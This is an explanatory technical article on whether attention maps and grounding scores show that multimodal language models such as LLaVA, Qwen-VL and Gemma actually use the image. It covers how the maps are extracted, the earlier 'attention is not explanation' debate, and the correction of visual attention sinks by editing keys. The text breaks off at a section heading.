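# Attention maps as a measure of visual grounding in multimodal language models

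## What an attention-based grounding score measures

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input. When it answers a question about a photograph, it may rely on the photograph or on what it learned about the world from text, and the answer alone does not show which. Attention weights seem to offer an easy way to find out, because the model already computes them and they set how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. Researchers display the weights over the image as a heat map, called an attention map, or reduce them to one number, called a grounding score. They treat high values as a sign that the answer is grounded in the image.

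How much that reading is worth depends on what the weights are.

### One question, one picture

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model common in this research, might be given a photograph of a street and the question "What number is on the front of the bus?" The model has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The vision encoder, a 24-layer network called CLIP, takes the image at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each of the 576 patches into a vector. The projector, a small two-layer network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. (The first LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this.) The resulting vectors, called image tokens, each represent one patch and sit in the input sequence just as word tokens do.

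The language model, a 32-layer decoder called Vicuna, receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence. Each layer updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Tokens exchange information only in the attention part of each layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that these models still use. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. A token's query determines what it reads, its key determines how well it matches other tokens' queries, and its value is the content it passes on:

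$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. For a single reading token with query $q$, the weight on token $i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the token receives the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. The weights are positive and add up to one. In a decoder, $j$ runs only over the token itself and the tokens before it, so when the image comes first, its keys and values are the same whatever the question is.

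A head is one such computation with its own learned matrices. A layer runs several heads side by side and combines their outputs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers of 16 heads each, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), so one text token yields 576 separate maps. To get a map, a researcher picks a text token, called the query position, and keeps only its weights on image tokens. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last text token because information flows forward, so that token has had access to the whole sentence. They then arrange the image weights back into the grid of patches.

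The weight $a_i$ multiplies a value $v_i$, so a large weight contributes almost nothing if $v_i$ is close to zero or later layers discard it. The vector at position $i$ also contains information from other patches, because the vision encoder's own attention layers mix information across the image.

### Two things called cross-attention

In the original sense, cross-attention is a separate layer whose queries come from one sequence and whose keys and values come from another. Vaswani and colleagues used it to let a translation model's decoder attend to the source sentence. *Flamingo* (2022) applied it to images by inserting new layers between those of a frozen pretrained language model, with queries from the text and keys and values from the image. A learned gate scales each new layer's output and starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered language model. Meta's Llama vision models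 use the same design, with a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Even Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision differ in what an attention map can show. Flamingo condenses the image into 64 vectors before the language model reads it, and none of these vectors has a fixed place in the picture. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *NVLM* that this step harmed the transcription of dense text in scanned documents. They attributed this to the mixing of image tokens, which can disrupt the spatial relations between patches. Llama 3.2 Vision skips this step. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), its 11-billion-parameter version reads a 560-pixel image as a 40 by 40 grid of patches. Its attention weights therefore correspond to places in the image.

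LLaVA, InternVL and the Qwen-VL models put image and text tokens in one sequence and process both with ordinary self-attention, without a separate cross-attention layer. One head's attention weights form a square table, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. Papers on these models use "cross-attention" to mean the block of this table with text rows and image columns. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), for example, refers to cross-attention maps in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

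The difference between cross-attention and self-attention matters most for scores that add up the weight on the image. In a separate cross-attention layer, the softmax covers only image tokens, so their weights sum to one whatever the question, and the total is uninformative. In self-attention, image and text tokens share a fixed total, and the image's share varies from head to head. Kang and colleagues found it low in most heads. The share also depends on prompt length, because a longer prompt adds terms to the softmax denominator and, other things equal, shrinks the image's share.

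Most of the evidence on grounding scores concerns scores computed from self-attention. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) is an exception. It reports that in Llama 3.2 Vision the same image tokens attract more of the attention in layer after layer. This pattern in the attention weights does not show whether those tokens contain the object in question.

### Four claims from one heat map

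People use the same heat map to support four different claims:

1. Routing: this head gave these image tokens a large weight.
2. Location: the object that the question asks about is here.
3. Dependence: the answer relied on this region and would have changed without it.
4. Correctness: the answer is right.

The bus example shows how each of these can hold without the next. Suppose a head puts most of its weight on a patch of blank sky, as some heads do whatever the question is (such patches are called visual attention sinks). The head does route information from that patch, but the bus is elsewhere. Now suppose the map falls on the bus number, but the user's message began "We are waiting for the 24." If we paint over the number in the photograph, the model still answers 24 because it can copy the number from the text, so the answer did not need the region the map correctly highlighted. If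 we delete that sentence from the message, painting over the number does change the answer, so the answer now depends on the right region. The answer is still wrong, because the bus is a 29 and the model misread it as 24.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image, because the model may have been able to answer from the text alone. An answer can also depend on a region that the last token barely attends to, if information from that region reaches the last token through an earlier text token.

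Attention weights alone support only claims about how a model routes information. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) calls attention a routing signal and "not a direct indicator of information use." In its example, a text-only model was told to avoid a certain word. In the cases where the pull toward the word was strongest, average attention to the word's mention in the instruction was nearly the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it complied (0.012).

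Localization tests the location claim by comparing the map with a region that a human marked, and some maps do very well on it. Kang and colleagues found that the average attention map over all heads and layers was sparse and noisy, but that the attention of a few heads regularly fell on the object a phrase described. Combining three of these heads gave results competitive with models fine-tuned for the task. On the validation part of RefCOCO, a standard set of objects with descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5 without further training, against 87.0 for the fine-tuned Shikra-7B. The comparison with human boxes shows that the object's location can be read from certain heads. It doesn't show whether the model used that information to produce its answer, so it doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' interpretation that such models focus on relevant regions in order to generate their text.

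That is a question of faithfulness, the agreement between a map and the parts of the image that the answer in fact depended on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, put it to an older generation of visual question answering models. They removed the input with the largest weight, $x^*$, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

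$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat{y}}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the region supported the answer, $\Delta C$ should be positive. On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, it was negative in 40 percent of cases for raw attention, meaning that the region with the most weight counted against the answer. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the figure to 6 percent. Softmax weights cannot be negative, so raw attention cannot show that a region counts against an answer. This limitation also applies to current systems, but the 40 percent figure may not, since the models tested were far smaller and picked from a fixed list of about three thousand answers.

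An attention-based grounding score is even further from measuring whether an answer is correct, because an explanation can accurately reflect how a model reached a wrong answer. Mann and colleagues measured how tightly attention clustered on the image in 3,090 cases pooled across their tests and found a correlation of 0.001 between the number of clusters and whether the answer was right. But this correlation concerns only the shape of the attention, and a tight cluster can be on the wrong object. Hiding the 30 percent of patches with the most attention did lower accuracy, by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the models needed something in those patches. However, hiding almost any third of a picture should lower accuracy somewhat, so this kind of test needs a comparison with randomly chosen patches.

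### The earlier debate about text models

Researchers had already argued about the practice of highlighting the words that get the most attention in a text-only model and presenting them as the reason for its prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They worked mostly with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a newsgroup task. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very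 little, and an optimizer could often find weights on quite different words that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was," with effectively the same prediction. There were exceptions. With a simple encoder that processed each word on its own, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero instead of replacing the weights, rescaled the rest and checked whether a text classifier's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In recurrent models that attend over sentences, neither erasure changed the decision for 84 to 90 percent of test documents. When only one did, it was usually the erasure of the largest weight, so attention carried some information. But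 in ten of 16 models, for more than half the documents, deleting items in order of gradient changed the decision with fewer deletions than deleting them in order of attention. The encoder was again part of the problem, because it spreads the signal from a few informative words across the vectors of many others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but disputing the substitute weights. They argued that a trained model computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights invented separately for each text do not describe any model that exists. They also argued that attention offers one explanation among others, so finding a second does not make the first false. When they fixed the weights to be equal for all words, performance barely fell on two news tasks (on one, 0.960 with equal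 weights against 0.964 with learned weights), so those tasks cannot help settle the dispute.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most telling experiment trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This was possible, though the imitators' attention could not differ from the original's as much as Jain and Wallace's substitutes did. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights in a simple network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights, which showed that the original attention had captured something real about which words mattered. Still, they concluded that the existence of imitators should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation," and that whether attention counts as an explanation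 depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. For images, an attention map that highlights the bus is plausible, and localization measures that plausibility.

The mixing problem also occurs with images, where it is probably worse. Liu and colleagues found that raw attention and most other methods pointed the wrong way more often in text classifiers with more layers, and a multimodal model has dozens of layers.

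The numerical results carry over less well to multimodal language models. The 2019 classifiers had one attention distribution just before the output, so replacing it replaced nearly everything the output layer received. A decoder has hundreds of attention heads, and a direct path carries every token's vector past each attention layer unchanged. Serrano and Smith tested neither multi-head attention nor self-attention, and warned that these might behave differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that when a model reduces a 179-word film review to a single yes-or-no score, many different attention weightings give the same result. It is harder to change the weights without changing a generated answer.

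Text classifiers also had only one source of evidence, the document that the attention weights covered. A multimodal model can draw on the image, the wording of the question and what its language model learned in training, but an attention map over the image covers only the image.

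## Reading the weights out of a model and placing them on the image

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the easiest model to get an attention map from. Each of its 576 image tokens still corresponds to one cell of the 24-by-24 patch grid, and all 32 layers use ordinary attention. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model with software that returns the attention weights. Fast implementations don't keep them, but the widely used Transformers library has a slower "eager" mode that does.
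2. Pick the query position and take that token's row from each head's attention table.
3. Keep only the 576 columns that belong to image tokens.
4. Arrange those 576 weights in 24 rows of 24.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and lay it on top.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads each produces 1,024 maps for every query token. For a sequence of 620 tokens, its full attention tables hold about 390 million weights, and the number grows with the square of the sequence length. A researcher who needs only one query position can save that token's query vector and all the keys, then compute that token's row of attention weights from them.

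Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Papers often treat the image tokens as the first in the sequence, but a system prompt usually precedes them. *FOCUS* (Zhong, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) says it ignores this prompt for simplicity. If the slice starts 30 tokens too early, everything on the map moves one row down and six columns to the right, and the map can still look reasonable.

Step 4 works because the order of the tokens preserves the layout of the picture. Counting from zero, token 300 is in row 12, column 12, and stands for a 14-pixel square that starts 168 pixels from the top and left edges. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) calls this reversible match the foundation of attention mapping. Many newer models complicate this match.

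For step 5, *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) interpolates between neighboring patches, which gives smooth blobs. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) gives each pixel the value of the nearest patch, which leaves visible squares. Both maps contain only 576 numbers, although the smooth one looks more precise. If the original photograph was 3,000 pixels wide, each number covers 125 pixels of that width. *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (Jhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which aims to point at parts of objects, such as the handle of a knife, reports that the center of the correct patch often misses the part.

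### Which token to read from

The query position decides what a map can be evidence of. It also changes which heads look useful.

**The last prompt token** gives one map for the whole question. The model predicts the first token of its answer from this position, so the map has some connection to the output. In a chat prompt, the last token is usually part of the template, not the question. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reads attention from a fixed token that starts the answer, while Kang and colleagues read it from the period at the end of the description.

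Jhang and colleagues object that one token may not capture a sentence with several concepts in it. Without changing the model itself, they trained a small module that builds a new query from the queries of all the text tokens. They report that this improves pointing. But the original model never computes that query, so the map shows what can be found using the model's image tokens, not what the model attended to.

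**The object's own words** give a map for a specific phrase, which suits a claim about where an object is in the image, but later words can't affect that map. In "the cup to the left of the plate," the model processes "cup" before "left," so the map for "cup" can't use "left" to identify the correct cup. The model also computes these maps before it produces any of the answer, so they would be the same whatever it answered.

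**Answer tokens** tie the map to the output, but it is easy to be off by one when picking the row. When the model answers "29," it predicts that token from the vector at the previous position. It computes the row for "29" afterwards, when predicting the next token, so the attention behind the choice of "29" is in the previous position's row.

Sometimes only the model's answer contains a word for the object. In *Attention-driven GUI Grounding*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to find the screenshot element that a user's request refers to. A request such as "take a photo as input" refers to the camera button without naming it, so they prompted the model to describe the relevant element first and read the attention of the words in that description. On mobile screens this raised accuracy from 71.8 to 86.4 percent for text elements, but only from 27.1 to 28.4 percent for icons.

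### Words made of several tokens

Models split longer words into several tokens, and most descriptions have more than one word, so a single object usually yields several maps per head. *OSPO* (2025), which deals with image generation, averages the maps of all the tokens in a noun phrase. Zhong and colleagues multiply the maps cell by cell, so only regions that score well for every token remain.

Suppose a picture has three patches, showing a red car, a blue car and a red awning. The token "red" puts weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 on them, and "car" puts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Averaging the two tokens' weights patch by patch gives 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, which favors the red car only modestly. Multiplying them instead gives 0.20, 0.04 and 0.05, and rescaling these products to sum to one gives the red car 0.69.

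Multiplying maps is riskier when they come from pieces of the same word. If a model splits "flamingo" into "flam" and "ingo," the first piece's map may have nothing to do with birds, but low values over the flamingo in that map would still reduce the product there. Reading from the last piece avoids this, because the model has the whole word by then.

Other papers keep more of the information in the separate maps. *Pay More Attention To Text In High-Resolution MLLMs* (2026) doesn't combine the token maps at this stage, because averaging with unrelated tokens dilutes the informative ones. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sums the maps of all text tokens, weighting each by the token's measured effect on the output. COOCo, by contrast, takes a plain average over the whole answer except the end marker, so words like "the"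 count as much as the object's name.

### From image tokens back to pixels

In many models, an image token does not correspond to a single patch. The hardest case is a resampler, a connector like Flamingo's that condenses the patches into a fixed number of tokens, so the attention weights on those tokens cannot be reshaped into a grid over the image.

MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model that Xu and colleagues used, has a resampler. Their solution was to multiply two sets of attention weights. The language model's weights show how much a text token $\mathcal{T}_j$ attends to each of the $Q$ condensed tokens. The resampler's own cross-attention weights show how much each condensed token drew on each of the $H \cdot W$ patches. The product assigns a score to every patch:

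$$R_j=\underbrace{\bar{A}_{llm}(\mathcal{T}_j)}_{1\times Q}\;\underbrace{A_{cross}}_{Q\times HW}$$

In an example with two condensed tokens and three patches, a text token puts 0.3 of its attention on the first condensed token and 0.1 on the second. The first condensed token draws on the patches in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second in the proportions 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first patch then scores 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the other two score 0.07 and 0.11. The scores add up to 0.4, the total attention that the text token puts on the image.

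Xu and colleagues then average the scores over the selected text tokens and give every pixel in a patch that patch's score. They apply a threshold of 0.5, find the connected regions that remain, and click on the center of the region with the highest average score.

This worked well for text. At finding a given piece of text on a web page, the method averaged 84.5 percent over ten image shapes, against 48.1 percent when the same model wrote out the coordinates. On ScreenSpot, a set of instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens, it scored 54.8 percent, slightly above the 53.4 percent of SeeClick, a model fine-tuned for such tasks. It did worse on icons, finding 29.3 percent of those on mobile screens, while SeeClick found 52.0 percent. The two-step map therefore preserves location well enough to click on a line of text, but it assumes that a condensed token carries the content of each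 patch in proportion to the resampler's weights, which need not be true.

Zhang and colleagues used the same multiplication for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. It also requires choosing a resampler layer, because the resampler can have several. InstructBLIP has 32 language-model layers and six resampler layers with cross-attention, which makes 192 combinations even after averaging over heads. COOCo applies the idea to the vision encoder, spreading each image token's weight over the picture according to the encoder's attention.

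LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 tile the image, encoding a reduced copy of the whole picture together with several crops at higher resolution. With a 24-by-24 grid and four crops, that makes 2,880 image tokens, and the bus appears twice, once in the reduced copy and once in the crops. The crops follow one another in the sequence, so anyone drawing the map first has to put them back in their original positions. Zhong and colleagues used only the crops, which they found better at capturing fine detail. The crops are enough to locate an object, but a score for how much attention the bus receives has to include both copies.

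Other models keep one picture but vary the grid. For Qwen2-VL, *FOCUS* (2026), a different paper from Zhong and colleagues', works out the grid from the image's dimensions. The number of tokens alone doesn't determine the grid, since 280 tokens could be 14 rows of 20 or 20 rows of 14. Gemma 4 lets the user set the number of image tokens, from 70 to 1,120, according to Datawhale's *Gemma 4 Model Introduction*. The highest setting has 16 times as many tokens sharing the attention as the lowest, so a weight of 0.01 on one token means something different at each.

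Token merging makes the attention map coarser. Qwen3.5 merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so one weight covers four patches. Enlarging the map does not restore the local detail lost in merging. In *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) needed precise outlines from this model, so they trained layers to project the merged tokens back onto the patch grid, then added features from the vision encoder to restore local detail.

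### Software that discards the weights

Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention compute a layer's output in small blocks and never store the full table of weights. This saves time and memory, and Qwen recommends one for Qwen3-VL, especially with several images or video. The weights are still part of the calculation, so a researcher with the model's files and enough memory can get them by switching to a slower mode that stores them.

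Zhong and colleagues avoided the switch. While generating text, a model keeps the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache. Their method, FOCUS, takes the value vector $v_t$ of a word that names the object and compares it with the value vector $v_i$ of each image token:

$$s_i=\frac{v_t\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

They arrange these similarities on the grid, combine the later layers, and propose regions around the highest values. They then ask the model whether each region contains the object, and the model answers the original question using the region with the most confident yes.

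On V\*Bench, which asks about very small objects, this method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.6 to 72.8 percent. Accuracy was only 51.3 percent with the map but no yes-or-no check, and 48.7 percent with the check but a random map. Using key vectors instead of value vectors gave a somewhat lower accuracy of 69.1 percent. These models rotate each key by an amount that depends on its position, which makes neighboring tokens look alike, but keys still did worse than values without the rotation.

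A FOCUS map looks like an attention map, but it shows the similarity between value vectors. Two tokens can have similar value vectors without either attending to the other, so the map can support a claim about where the object is but not about what the model attended to.

### Layers with partial weights or none

In many current open models, most layers do not have a full set of attention weights to return. *Gemma 4* (jianyuh, 2026) describes a model with sliding windows, in which most layers attend only to the last 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the model's size. There are five such layers for every layer that attends to everything (four in the smallest model). Suppose an image takes up 1,120 tokens and the window is 512. In a windowed layer, a text token right after the image can reach less than half of it, the bottom part. A token that comes after a 600-token question can't reach the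 image at all. An average over all layers would therefore favor the bottom of the image for reasons unrelated to the question.

Linear attention removes the weights altogether. A linear layer folds each token into a matrix of fixed size as it arrives, and later tokens read only the matrix. In Kimi K3, an open multimodal model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this matrix is 128 by 128 and replaces a cache with an entry for each token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. One can still calculate how much each earlier token contributed, but the coefficients can be negative and need not add up to one. FOCUS has no cached values to use in these layers either.

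Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B lists three linear-attention layers for every ordinary attention layer, and the largest open model in the same family has the same ratio. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention. According to SemiAnalysis, the other 24 are every fourth layer and the last one. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, restricts these ordinary layers too. In each one, a learned indexer picks at most 2,048 earlier tokens for the layer to attend to, so a blank area on the map may only mean that the indexer skipped it.

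| Model | Layers | Layers with weights on all earlier tokens | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 32 | none |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 10 | last 1,024 tokens only |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 8 | linear |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 60 | 15 | linear |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 24 | linear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 0 | 24 with at most 2,048 selected tokens, 69 linear |

Qwen3.5-9B has 16 heads in each of its eight ordinary attention layers, so it yields 128 maps per query token, an eighth of LLaVA's number. Information from the image also reaches the text through the 24 linear attention layers, which these maps don't cover. A low score in such a model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score in LLaVA that the answer didn't depend on the image.

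Research tools have only partly adapted to models like Qwen3.5. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, treats attention as optional in each Qwen3.5 layer, but its adapter replaces the multimodal configuration with a text-only one.

The APIs of closed models return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights or cached vectors. Zhang and colleagues could include GPT-4o when they measured how accuracy depends on the size of an object, but had to leave it out of their attention analysis. An open model can still be too large for a researcher to run. Kimi K3's parameters, for example, take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. A researcher can run a smaller open model on the same image and question, but the map will then show only the smaller model's attention.

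## Removing attention that does not depend on the question

Raw attention maps for one picture often have the same brightest patches whatever the question is, like the patch of blank sky in the bus example. Someone who sees only one of these maps could conclude that the model failed to detect the bus.

When the image comes first, the image tokens' keys don't change with the question, so a patch whose key matches almost any query will be bright for almost any question. The softmax exponentiates match scores, so a patch whose score is 5 points higher gets about 148 times as much weight.

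A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when nothing in the sequence is relevant to that head. Trained models usually put much of the unneeded weight on a text-sink, a text token that draws attention regardless of content and is often the first in the sequence. Its value vector is close to zero, so attending to it changes the head's output little. Some image tokens, called visual attention sinks, behave similarly. A token's position in the sequence and the padding around an image can also draw attention unrelated to the question.

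### Finding sinks by their hidden states

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B stay in the same places for different words, such as "knife" and "cup," in both the question and the generated answer. The sinks' hidden states, the vectors that the model's layers update, had extremely large values in two of their 4,096 dimensions, 1415 and 2533. The marker that begins the text sequence, a well-known text sink, had large values in the same two dimensions.

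These dimensions come from LLaMA-2, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5 descends, and multimodal training did not change them. Other language models have their own, such as 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ dimensions and a set $S$ of sink dimensions, Kang and colleagues compute

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in S}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}x_i^2}}$$

and count a token as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. At that threshold, one dimension out of 4,096 accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. They chose the value from a plot of 100 questions, in which the image tokens with high attention fell into two separate groups. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the large values appear at layer 2, and the sinks persist to the last layer.

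To test whether the model needs these tokens, Kang and colleagues used attention knockout to block all attention from text tokens to the sinks. Performance hardly changed on POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. The sinks also contributed much less than other image tokens to the vectors that attention adds to the text positions.

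The comparison with random tokens is uneven, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They drew new random tokens at every layer, while the sinks stay largely the same. With eight sinks and 32 layers, random masking could affect up to 256 of the 576 patches, although it would block most of them in only one layer. Setting weights to zero also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. The result is good evidence that POPE answers don't depend on the sinks, but the size of the gap between masking sinks and masking random tokens is less informative.

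The sinks' location is weaker evidence that they lack content. In Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5 percent of sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens. In the larger COCO dataset, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 percent. Sinks are therefore only slightly more likely than other image tokens to be in the background, and a method that discarded background tokens would not single them out.

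The simplest correction to an attention map is to set the weights of the detected sinks to zero. Detecting the sinks requires access to the language model's hidden states and knowing which of their dimensions to check for that model.

### A key direction shared with the text-sink

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for a feature that would identify sinks in many models. They studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma 4 and Pixtral families on V\*Bench, which provides a box around each object mentioned in its questions. These boxes cover 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the image tokens.

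Their definition of a sink uses attention alone. They average the weights over all heads in a layer and all question tokens, then compute each image token's share of the total attention on the image. A token is a sink if it lies outside the box around the target object and its share is at least 100 times what it would be under uniform attention. The threshold is about 3 percent for Qwen3-VL, which has about 3,300 image tokens, and more than 9 percent for Gemma 4, which has about 1,080, so the test is stricter for Gemma 4.

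At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received between 2 percent (InternVL3-8B) and 81 percent (Gemma 4 E2B) of the image attention, and more than 15 percent in seven of the ten models. In Pixtral-12B, a single token in a fixed place received 76 percent. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks stayed nearly the same. Tokens in both sets made up 73 to 92 percent of the tokens in either.

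The language model seems to affect how much image attention goes to sinks more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Sinks received 2 percent of the image attention in one and 24 percent in the other. The two models also differ in training, so the difference may have another cause.

If image sinks work like text-sinks, their keys should point in the same direction as the text-sink's key. Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured this with a centered cosine similarity. With $k_j$ for the key of image token $j$, $k_t$ for the text-sink's key and $\bar k$ for the average image key,

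$$c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_t-\bar k\rVert}$$

Subtracting $\bar k$ removes whatever all image keys have in common. $c_j$ is computed for each set of keys in a layer, and the results are averaged. A value of 1 means that the token's key differs from the average image key in the same direction as the text sink's key does.

They compared six features by AUC, the chance that a feature ranks a random sink above a random non-sink image token. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The centered cosine scored at least 0.99 in all seven models with strong sinks. The overall size of the hidden state averaged 0.80 and fell to 0.25 in the worst model. It separated sinks well in the Qwen3 models and Pixtral but not reliably in Gemma 4. Kang and colleagues' detector looks for large values in specific dimensions rather than a large vector, so this comparison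 did not quite test it.

A high AUC can still leave many false alarms when an image has thousands of tokens and only a few sinks. For each image, Zhang, Martin and colleagues took the tokens with the highest cosine, as many as the image had sinks, and counted how many were sinks. At least 95 percent were in the Qwen3 models with strong sinks, compared with 7 to 61 percent in Gemma 4.

Further experiments on 20 images showed that the direction causes the attention. Removing it from the sinks' keys in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced the sinks' share of the image attention from 68 percent to zero, while removing a random direction left their share at 66 percent. Giving eight random image tokens the text-sink's key raised their combined share from zero to 97 percent. With eight random keys of the same length instead, their share was 4 percent.

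### Editing the keys

This result suggests a correction that changes only the part of a key that makes it a sink. Let $\hat u$ be the direction of the text-sink's key, scaled to length one. The edit is

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\left(k_j\cdot\hat u-\operatorname*{median}_{i\in\text{image}}(k_i\cdot\hat u)\right)\hat u$$

Suppose a sink's key has a component of 9 along $\hat u$ and the median for the image is 1. The edit subtracts $8\hat u$, which leaves the sink with the same component as a typical patch. The rest of the key stays the same, so a question that matches the patch's content can still direct attention to it. Queries and values do not change.

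Zhang, Martin and colleagues apply the edit at every layer to image tokens whose centered cosine exceeds 0.5. They skip any layer where more than 2 percent of the image tokens pass this threshold, because the alignment there is a property of the whole image. They move keys to the median rather than to zero because in models like Pixtral, ordinary image keys point away from the text-sink, so a key with a component of zero would still stand out.

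The table gives their results on V\*Bench. The sinks' share is from the layer where it is highest, and the two target-box columns are averages over several layers.

| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Top token in target box, before | Top token in target box, after | Same answer after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
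| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 28% | 23% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8% | 60% | 59% | 93% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 59% | 59% | 97% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% | 16% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 63% | 1% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 81% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

On Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token never fell in the target box before the edit, but did in 47 percent of cases afterwards. Accuracy stayed at 73 percent, and the probabilities for the first answer token barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.004 nats, where zero means identical. On InternVL3-8B, the edit affected fewer than one token per image on average and 3 percent of answers still changed, which gives a rough idea of the background noise.

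The target object did not gain attention. In the four models with strong sinks and ordinary full attention, the freed attention went back to the text-sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. This is what the title means by "borrowed." The target became the brightest patch only because the sinks no longer outranked it. A score that adds up all attention on the image therefore falls after the edit, even though the model's answers do not change. Before the edit, that score would have counted the sinks' attention as evidence of grounding.

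The edit has little effect on the answers because sinks contribute little to the attention layer's output. In the same four models, sinks received 29 to 77 percent of the image attention but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of that output, measured by vector length.

Deleting very bright patches from the finished map works less well, because brightness alone can't distinguish a sink from an object that the model has found. Zhang, Martin and colleagues set every image token above 100 times uniform attention to zero, without using the target boxes. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the top token was then in the target box for 20 percent of images, against 45 percent with the key edit on the same images. On InternVL3-8B, the deletion reduced the rate from 62 to 50 percent, because 85 percent of the tokens above the threshold were on the target.

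### Where the edit fails

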